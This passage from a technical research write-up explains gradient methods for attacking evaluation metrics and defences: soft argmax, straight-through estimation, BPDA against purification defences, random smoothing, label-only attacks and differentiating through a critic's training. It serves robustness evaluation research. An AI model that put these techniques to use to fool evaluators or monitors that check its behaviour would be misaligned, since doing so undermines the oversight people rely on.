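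Marchant and colleagues attribute the improvement to consistency, but with five classes the new loss is not consistent. The improvement could also come from the gradients, since $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ spreads probability over all four other classes and the new loss can settle on one. The weight may matter too, because with five classes $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ would need four times the weight to switch at the right ratio. XGBoost also sets each step size from an estimate of the loss's curvature, and this estimate differs between the two losses. The experiment covers a single data set, so it cannot separate these causes.

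$-\log(1-q)$ can still be used as a training loss. Whatever loss produced it, a critic with a higher discrepancy on held-out data is closer to the best one, so an evaluator can train critics with several losses and keep the one with the highest held-out discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest splitting the held-out data, using one part to choose the critic and the other to measure its discrepancy, so that a discrepancy that is high by chance in the first part does not distort the bound.

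## Straight-through estimators, soft argmax and random smoothing

An attacker can keep the hard count as the score and use a smoother function only for the search direction. Soft argmax, straight-through estimation and random smoothing all do this, and each has a parameter that controls how closely the smoother function matches the count. With a close match, the gradient is almost always zero or very noisy, but with a looser one it may point away from the changes that would alter the count.

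### Soft argmax and its temperature

A program can store a predicted label as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. Soft argmax replaces this vector with probabilities computed from the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} .$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the probabilities approach the one-hot vector. To attack a disagreement rate, the attacker computes the probabilities $\pi$ for the reference model and $\pi'$ for the critic, replaces the zero-one loss at each input with $1 - \sum_k \pi_k \pi'_k$, and differentiates the average with respect to the pixels. After each step, the attacker can count the actual disagreements and keep the data that gave the best count.

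With two classes and a known correct label, the soft count at an input with margin $m$ is $c = 1/(1+e^{-m/\tau})$, and its slope is $c(1-c)/\tau$. The table compares two inputs with a hard count of 0, one well inside the correct region ($m=-1$) and one almost on the boundary ($m=-0.01$).

| Temperature | Soft count at $m=-1$ | Slope at $m=-1$ | Soft count at $m=-0.01$ | Slope at $m=-0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
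| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $4\times10^{-42}$ | 0.27 | 20 |

At a temperature of 1, the soft count adds a quarter of an error for an input that the model classifies correctly by a comfortable margin. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 removes this bias, but leaves almost no gradient outside a narrow band around the decision boundary. An attacker who starts outside the band therefore has no useful gradient to follow, just as with the zero-one loss. One remedy is to start with a high temperature and lower it during the search.

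With more classes, a high temperature can also put perturbations in the wrong order. In the earlier seven-class example, perturbation A left the model's prediction correct and perturbation B made it wrong. At $\tau = 1$ the soft count is 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, so an attacker would choose A. At $\tau = 0.5$ the values are 0.27 and 0.60, the correct order. At $\tau = 0.1$ they are 0.000006 and 0.88, close to the hard values of 0 and 1, but an attacker who starts from A then has almost no gradient to follow.

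### Gumbel noise for sampled choices

Some metrics depend on labels that a model samples at random, as when a language-model judge samples its verdict from its output probabilities. The expected metric is then smooth in the logits $s$, but computing its gradient exactly requires evaluating the metric once for every possible choice. The Gumbel-softmax method avoids this by adding independent noise $G_k = -\log(-\log U_k)$ to the logits, with each $U_k$ uniform between 0 and 1. The argmax of $s + G$ is then distributed exactly according to $\mathrm{softmax}(s)$. The attacker replaces this argmax with $\mathrm{softmax}((s+G)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature, differentiates with the noise held fixed, and averages the gradient over several draws.

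*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses the method to fit simulations of random events, notes that a low temperature brings the samples close to one-hot vectors and reduces bias, but increases the variance of the gradient. With two equally likely classes, the correct slope of the choice probability with respect to the difference in logits is 0.25. The estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.6 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 2.0 at $\tau = 0.01$, because most draws give a value near zero and a few give a very large one. Reducing the random error to a tenth of the slope takes roughly 570 draws at $\tau = 0.1$ and 6,600 at $\tau = 0.01$.

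If the metric uses the argmax label without sampling, adding Gumbel noise changes what the attacker measures. The average over the noise then describes a randomised version of the model, which can err on inputs that the real model labels correctly.

### Straight-through estimation

The straight-through estimator leaves the hard value in the calculation and changes only its derivative. In code it is one line:

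$$\hat{y} = y_{\text{soft}} + \mathrm{sg}\,(y_{\text{hard}} - y_{\text{soft}}),$$

where the stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ passes its argument on unchanged but has a derivative of zero. On the forward pass the soft terms cancel and $\hat{y}$ equals the hard label. On the backward pass only the derivative of $y_{\text{soft}}$ remains. The tuning parameters are the choice of soft function and its temperature.

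Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version treats a hard threshold as the identity function during backpropagation, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. They also tried multiplying by the derivative of a sigmoid, which worked less well in their networks. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the name now covers both this crude replacement and a more principled estimator for neurons that switch on at random.

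For a plain error count, straight-through estimation gives the same gradient as soft argmax, because the count is a linear average of the hard labels' losses and both methods use the soft derivative for each term. The only advantage of straight-through estimation here is that the program computes the true count as it runs. The methods differ when a non-linear function is applied to the hard labels, because straight-through estimation then takes that function's slope at the hard value.

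Agreement between two models is such a case, since it multiplies one label vector by another. Suppose the attacker wants the models to agree, but the reference model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the critic gives it 0.4. With soft argmax at $\tau=1$, the slope of the agreement is $-0.02$ with respect to the reference model's logit difference and $0.19$ with respect to the critic's, so the attack concentrates on changing the critic's label. With straight-through estimation, the slopes are $-0.09$ and $0.24$, so the attack pushes the reference model much harder towards class 0 while it pushes the critic towards class 1, and if both labels flip, the models still disagree.

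Paulus and colleagues warn that applying the straight-through estimator separately to two functions can make the gradient of their product zero where a soft version of the whole product would have a useful slope. For example, an attacker on the error bound might count the inputs where the model errs (hard indicator $a$) and the critic repeats the model's label (hard indicator $b$). The derivative of $ab$ is $b\,a' + a\,b'$, where $a'$ and $b'$ are the soft derivatives. Both terms are zero when the model is right and the critic disagrees with it, because $a$ and $b$ are then both zero. The attacker can avoid this by treating the product as a single function, using $ab$ on the forward pass and the derivative of the soft product on the backward pass.

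### When the straight-through direction is right

The clearest guarantee applies to sampled choices. Let $f(D)$ be a smooth function of a one-hot vector $D$, and let $I_i$ be the vector for choice $i$. The exact gradient of the expected value depends on the differences $f(I_i) - f(I_j)$. The straight-through estimator at $\tau = 1$ in effect replaces each difference with

$$\nabla f(I_j)\cdot(I_i - I_j),$$

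which extends the slope at one choice in a straight line to the other. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) therefore describes the estimator as unbiased for a first-order approximation of the true gradient. If $f$ is linear, the approximation is exact. If $f$ bends between the choices, averaging more samples will not remove the error.

For hard thresholds inside a network, the guarantees are weaker. Bengio and colleagues noted that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of neurons but not necessarily through several. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) studied networks whose activations take only a few values. It proved that, on average over the data, the estimator gives a descent direction if the stand-in is a ReLU (zero for negative inputs, the identity for positive ones) or a ReLU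 capped at 1. The identity has no such guarantee, and training with it can be unstable near some minima because the estimated gradient does not vanish there. In experiments on CIFAR-10, training with the identity or the uncapped ReLU sometimes moved from a good minimum to a much worse one. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) extended this theory to classification and to more general quantised activations.

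These theorems all concern training weights against an average over many inputs. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes one input at a time, so errors that would cancel in an average may not cancel.

With rounding, the straight-through gradient can have the wrong sign. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) considers minimising $g(\mathrm{round}(\theta))$ with $g(\psi) = \psi^3 - \psi/4$. At the integers $-1$, 0 and 1, $g$ is $-0.75$, 0 and 0.75, so lowering $\theta$ far enough always reduces the objective. But for $\theta$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5 the rounded value is 0, where the slope of $g$ is $-\tfrac14$, so gradient descent with the straight-through estimator raises $\theta$. Just above 0.5 the rounded value is 1, where the slope is 2.75, so the next step lowers $\theta$ again. Plain gradient descent therefore gets stuck around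 0.5. Using a smoother function in place of rounding does not help, because its derivative is positive and does not change the sign of the gradient. The paper calls this an occasional flaw and notes that momentum can carry the optimiser past it.

### A counterexample with two choices

Le and Ngo (2026), in *AAC*, found a similar reversal when choosing landmarks for a route-finding program. The program uses stored distances from a few landmarks to compute lower bounds on route length, and higher bounds make the search faster. In their example, the difference in stored distances is 2 for the first landmark and $-1$ for the second. The bound is the absolute value of this difference, so the bounds are 2 and 1.

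Let $p$ be the weight on the first landmark. The soft objective is

$$|2p - (1-p)| = |3p - 1|,$$

which the program wants to maximise. At $p = 0.4$ its slope is $+3$. The hard choice at that point is the second landmark, because its weight is 0.6. The forward pass therefore computes $|-1| = 1$, and the backward pass uses the slope of the absolute value at $-1$, which is $-1$. Multiplied by 3, this gives $-3$. A step uphill lowers $p$, which reduces the soft objective and moves away from the better landmark.

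The soft objective is not fully reliable either, since its slope is also $-3$ when $p$ is below one third, but that slope is at least the gradient of an actual function. The straight-through update is $-3$ for every $p$ below one half and $+3$ above it. Integrating it from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$ gives a total change of 0, whereas the bound rises from 1 to 2. Le and Ngo conclude that no continuous function joining the two hard values has this update as its gradient.

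Sampling the landmark does not correct the sign of the straight-through estimate. If the program chooses the first landmark with probability $p$, the expected bound is $1 + p$, so the correct slope is $+1$. At $p = 0.4$, the straight-through estimate is $+3$ in 40% of draws and $-3$ in 60%, which averages to $-0.6$. This matters for metrics that contain an absolute value, such as the measure of subgroup unfairness that Kearns and colleagues use.

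In Le and Ngo's larger experiments, a selector trained with exact gradients of a different relaxation reduced the number of graph nodes searched by 1.9% to 22.7% compared with a standard method of spacing out landmarks, in all 19 combinations of graph and memory budget. Their straight-through selector increased the number in 11 of 12 comparisons with the standard method on city street networks. The two selectors differ in more than their gradients, but the best soft solution for the straight-through selector is provably as good as the best discrete one, so its weak results came from the optimisation rather than from a limit on what it could represent.

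### Estimators with less bias or less variance

ReinMax, a 2023 method, reduces the bias by averaging the slopes at both choices instead of using the slope at one. For the two landmarks, these slopes are $-3$ and $+3$, so the expected ReinMax gradient is 0. The gradient no longer has the wrong sign, but it gives no direction, because two slopes can't capture the sharp bend in the absolute value.

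The method's other drawback is noise. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a standard deviation of 7.400 for ReinMax gradients and 2.733 for ordinary straight-through ones in a small generative model with discrete internal variables. They traced the noise to the sampled choice, which ReinMax also uses in its backward formula. Using the most likely choice there instead cut the standard deviation to 2.873 but introduced too much bias to be useful.

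They propose two compromises. ReinMax-Rao averages part of the gradient over several Gumbel noise vectors that all lead to the same choice. ReinMax-CV adds a correction term that is closely correlated with the noise, to cancel some of it. The table shows the test loss after training on handwritten digits (lower is better). The columns give the number of categories per variable and the number of variables.

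| Estimator | 8 categories, 4 variables | 16 categories, 12 variables | 64 categories, 8 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 114.46 | 115.45 |
| Straight-through with Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 102.71 | 106.03 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 100.86 | 103.35 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 100.32 | 102.76 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 100.57 | 102.96 |

ReinMax lowers the loss by 10 to 14 points compared with the plain estimator, and the new estimators lower it by less than one more point. Averaging over Gumbel noise also makes an estimator about three times slower. ReinMax-Rao had the lowest training loss in the settings with the most categories, which Wang and Bui take as a sign that low variance matters more as problems grow. An attacker targeting a metric with fixed argmax labels has no sampling noise to remove, so these improvements help mainly against models that sample their outputs.

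### The same shortcut through a preprocessing step

Some defences clean an image before they classify it. If $g$ is the cleaning step, $f$ the classifier and $L$ the attacker's loss, the exact gradient is

$$J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z))\Big|_{z=g(x)},$$

where the Jacobian $J_g$ measures how each cleaned pixel responds to each original one. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its Jacobian is zero almost everywhere. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real $g$ forward and uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in backward. The usual stand-in is the identity. The attacker cleans the image, computes the gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it unchanged to the original. This is straight-through estimation for a whole preprocessing step.

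BPDA can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that run an optimisation to turn each image into a set of parameters, then classify those parameters. Ordinary gradient attacks had little effect. When the attack replaced the derivative of the optimisation with the identity, accuracy dropped sharply on two sets of small greyscale images. Much of the apparent robustness had therefore come from the optimisation loop weakening the gradients.

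The identity is a reasonable stand-in for JPEG, whose output follows its input closely, but a poor one for a diffusion-based purifier, which adds noise to the image and then removes it in many steps. Even if the result looks like the original, the purifier may erase one small perturbation and amplify another, whereas the identity leaves both unchanged. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list BPDA as ineffective against such purifiers.

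### How far BPDA overstates robustness

Diffusion purifiers are differentiable, but the usual way of computing their gradients stores every intermediate step and runs out of memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the intermediate images and their noise, then use them to recompute one step at a time on the backward pass. The gradient is exact and GPU memory stays constant, but the running time doubles.

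They compared this attack with BPDA on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Because purification is random, both attacks averaged gradients over 20 runs at each step, and they purified each attacked image 50 times during evaluation. One of the three defences replaces diffusion with an energy-based model, which moves the image towards more typical ones in 1,500 noisy steps.

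| Purifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |
| Diffusion, continuous time | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |

BPDA overstated robustness by 41 to 44 percentage points. When the budget limited the total squared change instead of the largest change per pixel, the overstatement was 12 to 31 points. The energy-based result comes from a version that Du and colleagues retrained with smooth activations. The original non-smooth model had similar accuracy under BPDA, but they give no exact-gradient result for it.

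A second comparison shows that an approximate gradient can work far better than the identity. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested three diffusion defences with BPDA and with gradients from a surrogate purification process. Accuracy was 81.90%, 79.88% and 88.40% under BPDA, but 47.98%, 36.72% and 56.05% under the surrogate gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, had already recommended this kind of attack, which approximates the full process with fewer denoising steps. Surrogate gradients reflect how the purifier responds to the input, while the identity does not.

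Wang and colleagues replace the purifier on the forward pass too. They craft images against one fast diffusion purifier, without access to the others, and find that the images defeat filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, at half the pixel budget. All the purifiers feed the same classifier, which the attacker knows.

Researchers still use the identity. *PurSAMERE* (2026) evaluates a new purifier with it because the cleaning step includes clipping and an iterative optimisation. It uses 20 and 200 attack steps to make up for the approximate gradient, but more steps help only if the gradient's direction is roughly right, not if it is wrong in the same way at every step.

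The identity is not available for a re-solved critic. Training turns a data set into weights of a different size, so there is no natural way to pass a gradient unchanged from the weights back to the data.

### Random smoothing

Random smoothing needs no derivative of any kind. It replaces the metric $V$ with its average over Gaussian noise,

$$V_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(x + \sigma u)\big], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

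which is smooth for any positive noise level $\sigma$, even if $V$ is a staircase. Its gradient depends only on values of $V$:

$$\nabla V_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V(x+\sigma u) - V(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u\right].$$

The attacker draws a random direction $u$, evaluates the hard metric with the current data shifted along $u$ and against it, multiplies the difference by $u$, and averages over many draws. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed metric, which differs from the hard metric.

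In the staircase example, an attacker at $z = 0.9$ is 0.1 away from a drop of $\tfrac16$. For a single step of height $H$ at distance $d$, the slope of the smoothed metric has size $H\,\varphi(d/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Size of the slope | Pairs that give a non-zero difference | Change in the metric's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00001 | 1 in 1.7 million | almost none |
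| 0.1 | 0.40 | 32% | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 62% | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 92% | 0.077 |

The slope is steepest when the noise level equals the distance to the step. With much less noise, both evaluations almost always fall on the same flat stretch, and the slope estimate from a few thousand draws would be exactly zero. With much more noise, the average blurs this step with others further away. The attacker doesn't know the distance in advance, so has to try several noise levels. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the estimate from a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.29, as large as the slope, so about 100 pairs reduce the random error to a tenth of the slope.

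Soft argmax is closely related to random smoothing. If logistic noise with scale $\tau$ is added to a two-class margin $m$ instead of to the pixels, the average zero-one loss is exactly $1/(1+e^{-m/\tau})$, which is a two-class soft argmax with temperature $\tau$. An attacker who can read the logits can therefore compute this kind of smoothing without sampling. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* notes more generally that a surrogate derivative can be interpreted as the true gradient of a noisy network.

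### The cost in high dimension

With noise on the pixels, each pair of evaluations measures the slope along only one random direction. If the metric is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the cosine of the angle between the average of $N$ estimates and the true gradient in $d$ dimensions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d+1}} .$$

For a colour image with 150,528 numbers, a thousand pairs of evaluations give an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is 0.08, so the two are nearly at right angles. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 evaluations, for one step of the attack.

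With a frozen critic, each image contributes separately to the count, so the attacker can estimate all the images' gradients in parallel. Re-solving the critic links the images, so the whole data set acts as a single input. For 68 images, the size of Rosenfeld and Garg's smallest target sets, that input has about 10 million dimensions. Estimating its gradient to a cosine of 0.5 with the true gradient takes 3.4 million pairs of evaluations, and each evaluation requires training a critic.

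*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to attack classifiers with fewer queries. An early method used finite differences along every dimension. Later ones draw noise from a smaller space, such as the main directions of variation in the data or the low-frequency patterns that make up most of an image. If 3,072 such patterns were enough, reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 1,000 pairs, but the attacker could not find a weakness outside those patterns. Other attacks don't use gradients. They try random changes to small square blocks and keep those that help.

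### Attacks that see only labels

With hard labels in high dimension, random smoothing can also give a gradient estimate of zero for an image that is very easy to attack. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a straight-line distance of 0.5 from an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per value moves the image only about 0.03 towards or away from the boundary, so crossing it would take a deviation of more than 16 standard deviations. Every sampled label is therefore the same, and the estimated gradient is zero. A deliberate change of 0.03 per value can move the image up to 11.6 in a single direction, because all the changes add up.

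Attackers who receive only the top label get around this by starting at the decision boundary. They take an image that the classifier already gets wrong, search along the line between it and the original until the label changes, and sample noise around that point. About half the samples fall on each side of the boundary. Adding the noise vectors on the wrong-label side and subtracting the others estimates the direction away from the correct class. The attackers use this direction to find another boundary point closer to the original image, then repeat the process. The attack that Reza and colleagues build on searches for the new point along a semicircle.

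Reza and colleagues' attack also receives the class probabilities. It weights each noise vector by how much it raises the probability of the wanted classes, so it can estimate a direction even where every sample has the same label. Their targeted attacks have to reach a narrow region of the input space, and this estimate lets them find a good starting point on the boundary instead of a random one.

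When a neural network's logits are available, differentiating the logits usually takes less computation than random smoothing. This doesn't work for decision trees, because a tree's scores are constant between its thresholds, so even the raw scores have zero gradient with respect to the data. Marchant and colleagues' critics for the heart-disease records were decision trees. Smoothing suits these critics better than it suits image classifiers, because a patient record has few columns and a few hundred evaluations can give a usable direction.

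## Differentiating through the critic's own optimisation

Even when every loss is smooth, the attacker's gradient has an indirect part, because changing the data also changes the critic trained on it. Sometimes this part is zero and the attacker can ignore it. Otherwise, the attacker needs the derivative of the trained critic with respect to its training data.

Let $z$ be the attacked data, $w$ the critic's weights, and $L(w,z)$ the smooth loss that the evaluator minimises to train the critic. The trained weights are $w^*(z)$, and the attacker's objective is $F(w^*(z), z)$. An example in which $z$ and $w$ are single numbers makes the methods easy to check:

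$$L(w,z) = \tfrac12(w-z)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2 .$$

The first term is smallest at $w = z$ and the second at $w = 0$. The best critic lies halfway between, at $w^* = z/2$, so the exact derivative $dw^*/dz$ is 0.5.

### When the attacker can ignore the critic's movement

Suppose that the attacker's objective is the critic's own training loss, so that $F = L$. Let $V(z) = \min_w L(w,z)$ be its lowest value. The chain rule gives

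$$\frac{dV}{dz} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}(w^*,z) + \left(\frac{dw^*}{dz}\right)^{\!\top} \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}(w^*,z)}_{=\,0} .$$

The last factor is zero because $w^*$ minimises $L$. The attacker can therefore hold the critic fixed, differentiate with respect to the data alone, and still get the exact gradient. Economists call this the envelope theorem. It also holds for maxima, and it applies here even though the attacker and evaluator want to move the shared quantity in opposite directions.

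In the example, $V(z) = z^2/4$. At $z = 2$ the critic is 1 and the loss is 1. If the attacker moves $z$ to 2.1, the loss rises to 1.105 with the critic held fixed and to 1.1025 with the critic re-solved. The two losses differ by the square of the critic's movement, so both curves have slope 1 at $z = 2$.

The theorem requires the derivative of $V$ to exist. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) applies the theorem to image generators trained against a second network, whose role resembles the critic's. The paper notes that Danskin's theorem, a close relative, makes different assumptions and in general gives only directional derivatives.

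The critic must also be fully trained. If training stops at $w = 0.875$ instead of 1, the fixed-critic gradient at $z = 2$ is 1.125 instead of 1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that solving the inner problem inexactly can produce a useless direction, or none at all. Practitioners often accept this risk. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because projected gradient descent solves the inner problem only approximately, but reports that the training works well in practice.

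### When attacker and critic use different objectives

If $F$ is not the critic's training loss, $\partial F/\partial w$ is usually not zero at $w^*$, so the indirect part remains. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau point out in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (2020) that the fixed-critic gradient then does not estimate the true gradient, however well the critic is trained. If the attacker's objective in the example is $F = w$, the fixed-critic gradient is 0 because $F$ does not contain $z$, while the true derivative is 0.5.

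The attack on the error bound has this mismatch between the critic's training objective and its score. The evaluator trains the critic on a surrogate loss but scores it with the zero-one loss, so the attacker's smooth version of the score may not match the surrogate. The evaluator also trains and scores the critic on different halves of the data. With the critic held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to the training half is therefore zero, as it is for $z$ when $F = w$.

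The third mismatch arises because the shorter objective of Marchant and colleagues leaves out the critic's disagreement on source data. At the best critic, the source and target parts of the training loss have nonzero slopes in $w$ that cancel. The envelope theorem therefore fails for the target part alone, even if the attacker uses the critic's own loss. In the example, let $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ be the target part and $\tfrac12 w^2$ the source part. Once the critic is re-solved, the target part equals $z^2/8$, and its slope in $z$ is 0.5 at $z = 2$. The fixed-critic gradient is 1, twice the true value.

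The attacker can reduce this problem by scoring the critic with its whole training loss, provided both halves of the data are large and similar. The slope of that loss in $w$ is then nearly zero on the scoring half too, so small changes to the training half have little effect on the score, and the indirect part of the gradient matters less.

### When critics tie

The attacker wants to minimise a maximum, the highest discrepancy any critic can reach. Danskin's theorem covers the case where several critics tie for this maximum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version that requires each critic's score to be convex in the data. The gradient of any tied critic, or any weighted average of these gradients, is then a subgradient of the maximum, meaning the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of the maximum from below.

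A step against a subgradient does not always reduce the maximum. Suppose the attacker can change two pixels by $a$ and $b$, and two critics' scores start equal and change by $2a + b$ and $-a + b$. The first critic's gradient is $(2,1)$. A small step of size $s$ against it sets $a = -2s$ and $b = -s$. The first score falls by $5s$, but the second rises by $s$, and so does the maximum. Lowering $b$ alone reduces both scores. The attacker can find this direction by computing the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which is $(0,1)$, with weights $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$.

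Researchers overlooked this problem in adversarial training, which minimises the loss under the worst perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made this kind of training popular, used Danskin's theorem to argue that a step against the gradient at any one worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. The proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the loss and infers that the opposite step lowers it. This inference holds for smooth functions but can fail at a kink, where a function can rise in both directions.

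*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the loss at every learning rate. Their corrected direction made networks robust faster early in training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations), which Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain.

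Ties for best critic are a greater concern when attacking a metric, because lowering the best critic's score tends to produce them. Evaluators often train many critics from random starting points (Marchant and colleagues used 30). An attacker can do the same and look for a step that lowers all the leading critics' scores at once.

### Five ways to handle the moving critic

The methods differ in how much of the critic's training they use and in what they cost.

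| Method | What the attacker does | Extra memory | Work per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | moves the data with the critic fixed, then updates the critic | none | part of one training run |
| Unrolling | differentiates through every training step | a copy of the weights for each training step | one training run and a backward pass of similar length |
| Implicit differentiation | solves a linear system at the trained critic | a few vectors as long as the weights | one training run and the solve |
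| Value-function penalty | trains a second critic that partly serves the attacker's objective | the second critic | two training runs |
| Finite differences | retrains the critic after changing each number in the data | one extra critic | one training run per number, plus one |

The simplest method is **alternating updates**, which switches between changing the data and training the critic. Marchant and colleagues changed the images 20 times and trained the critic for five epochs, or passes through the data, after each change. The total of 100 epochs matches what they used to train an ordinary critic once. The method works when the envelope theorem applies and the critic stays close to optimal as the data change. When $F = w$, it never changes the data, because the gradient with the critic held fixed is zero. When two critics are nearly tied, it can step back and forth between data sets for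 which different critics are optimal.

Marchant and colleagues use the same objective for the training half as for the scoring half. They move training images to where the current critic agrees with the reference model. This gives a non-zero direction, but it is not the derivative of the bound, and the retrained critic may still disagree with the reference model on those images.

### Unrolling the training steps

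Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the critic by $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$. Differentiating both sides with respect to the data gives a rule for the critic's sensitivity:

$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{dz} = \left(I - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\right)\frac{dw_t}{dz} - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial z} .$$

In the example, with $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the update is $w_{t+1} = 0.5\,w_t + 0.25\,z$. The derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $z$ is 0.25 after one step, 0.375 after two and 0.4375 after three, and its distance from 0.5 halves with each step.

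Automatic differentiation applies this rule backwards, from the final objective to the data, so it needs the weights from every training step. A linear critic on ten logits has 110 weights, and storing them for 10,000 steps takes about 4 megabytes. A linear critic on 2,048 features has 20,490 weights and needs about 820 megabytes. A deep critic with 25 million weights would need a terabyte. Adam-family optimisers keep two more numbers per weight, which triples these amounts.

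Truncated unrolling saves memory by backpropagating through only the last few optimisation steps. In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found that this often performs about as well as the exact gradient while taking half the computing time and far less memory. They tested it on hyperparameter tuning and on meta-learning, in which a model learns from many tasks how to learn new ones.

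The steps that truncation drops matter most where the critic's loss is nearly flat. Along a direction with curvature $c$, backpropagating through the last $k$ steps of size $\eta$ recovers a fraction $1 - (1-\eta c)^k$ of the critic's response. With $\eta = 0.25$, three steps recover 87.5% of the response when $c = 2$, but only 1.5% when $c = 0.02$. The critic moves furthest along its flattest directions, so truncation can miss the changes that would help an attacker most.

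Ablin and colleagues warn that when the critic's training is unrolled to the start, its weights can converge while their derivatives do not. Both converge for gradient descent on a strongly convex loss (one whose curvature stays above some positive level). However, the bound on the derivatives' error has an extra factor that grows with the number of steps, so it shrinks more slowly than the bound on the weights' error. If the loss has several minima, the unrolled gradient describes the training run that the attacker simulated, but the evaluator may start from different weights and reach a different critic.

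### Implicit differentiation

An attacker can also find how the critic moves from the condition it satisfies at its optimum, $\partial L/\partial w = 0$. This condition has to keep holding as $z$ changes, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\,\frac{dw^*}{dz} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial z} = 0 .$$

Substituting the solution into the chain rule gives the hypergradient, the derivative that includes the critic's movement:

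$$\frac{dF}{dz} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z\,\partial w}\,v, \qquad \text{where } \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\,v = \frac{\partial F}{\partial w} .$$

In the example with $F = w$, the second derivative is 2, so $v = 0.5$. The mixed derivative is $-1$, so the hypergradient is 0.5.

For a critic with 110 weights, attackers can solve the linear system directly. With 20,490 weights, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) would take 1.7 gigabytes, so attackers use the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of the Hessian with a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing the matrix.

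Ablin and colleagues compared the fixed-critic, unrolled and implicit gradients when the critic's training has not finished. If the attacker and critic share a loss, the fixed-critic gradient's error is proportional to the critic's distance from its optimum. The implicit gradient's error is then proportional to the square of that distance, and unrolling comes close to the same rate. If the losses differ, the unrolled and implicit errors are both only proportional to the distance. The values in the example after three training steps at $z = 2$ are as follows.

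| Gradient | $F = L$ (exact value 1) | $F = w$ (exact value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic held fixed | 1.125 | 0 |
| Unrolled | 1.016 | 0.4375 |
| Implicit | 1 | 0.5 |

The implicit gradient is exact here only because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. In general, the method needs three conditions that can fail. First, the critic must be close to an optimum, so stopping training early causes errors. Second, an optimum must exist. A linear critic that fits its training labels perfectly under cross-entropy has none, because scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further. Third, the conjugate gradient method needs positive curvature in every direction that matters. Linear critics have no negative curvature under Rosenfeld and Garg's convex loss, but they may under $-\log(1-q)$, which is not convex with more than two classes.

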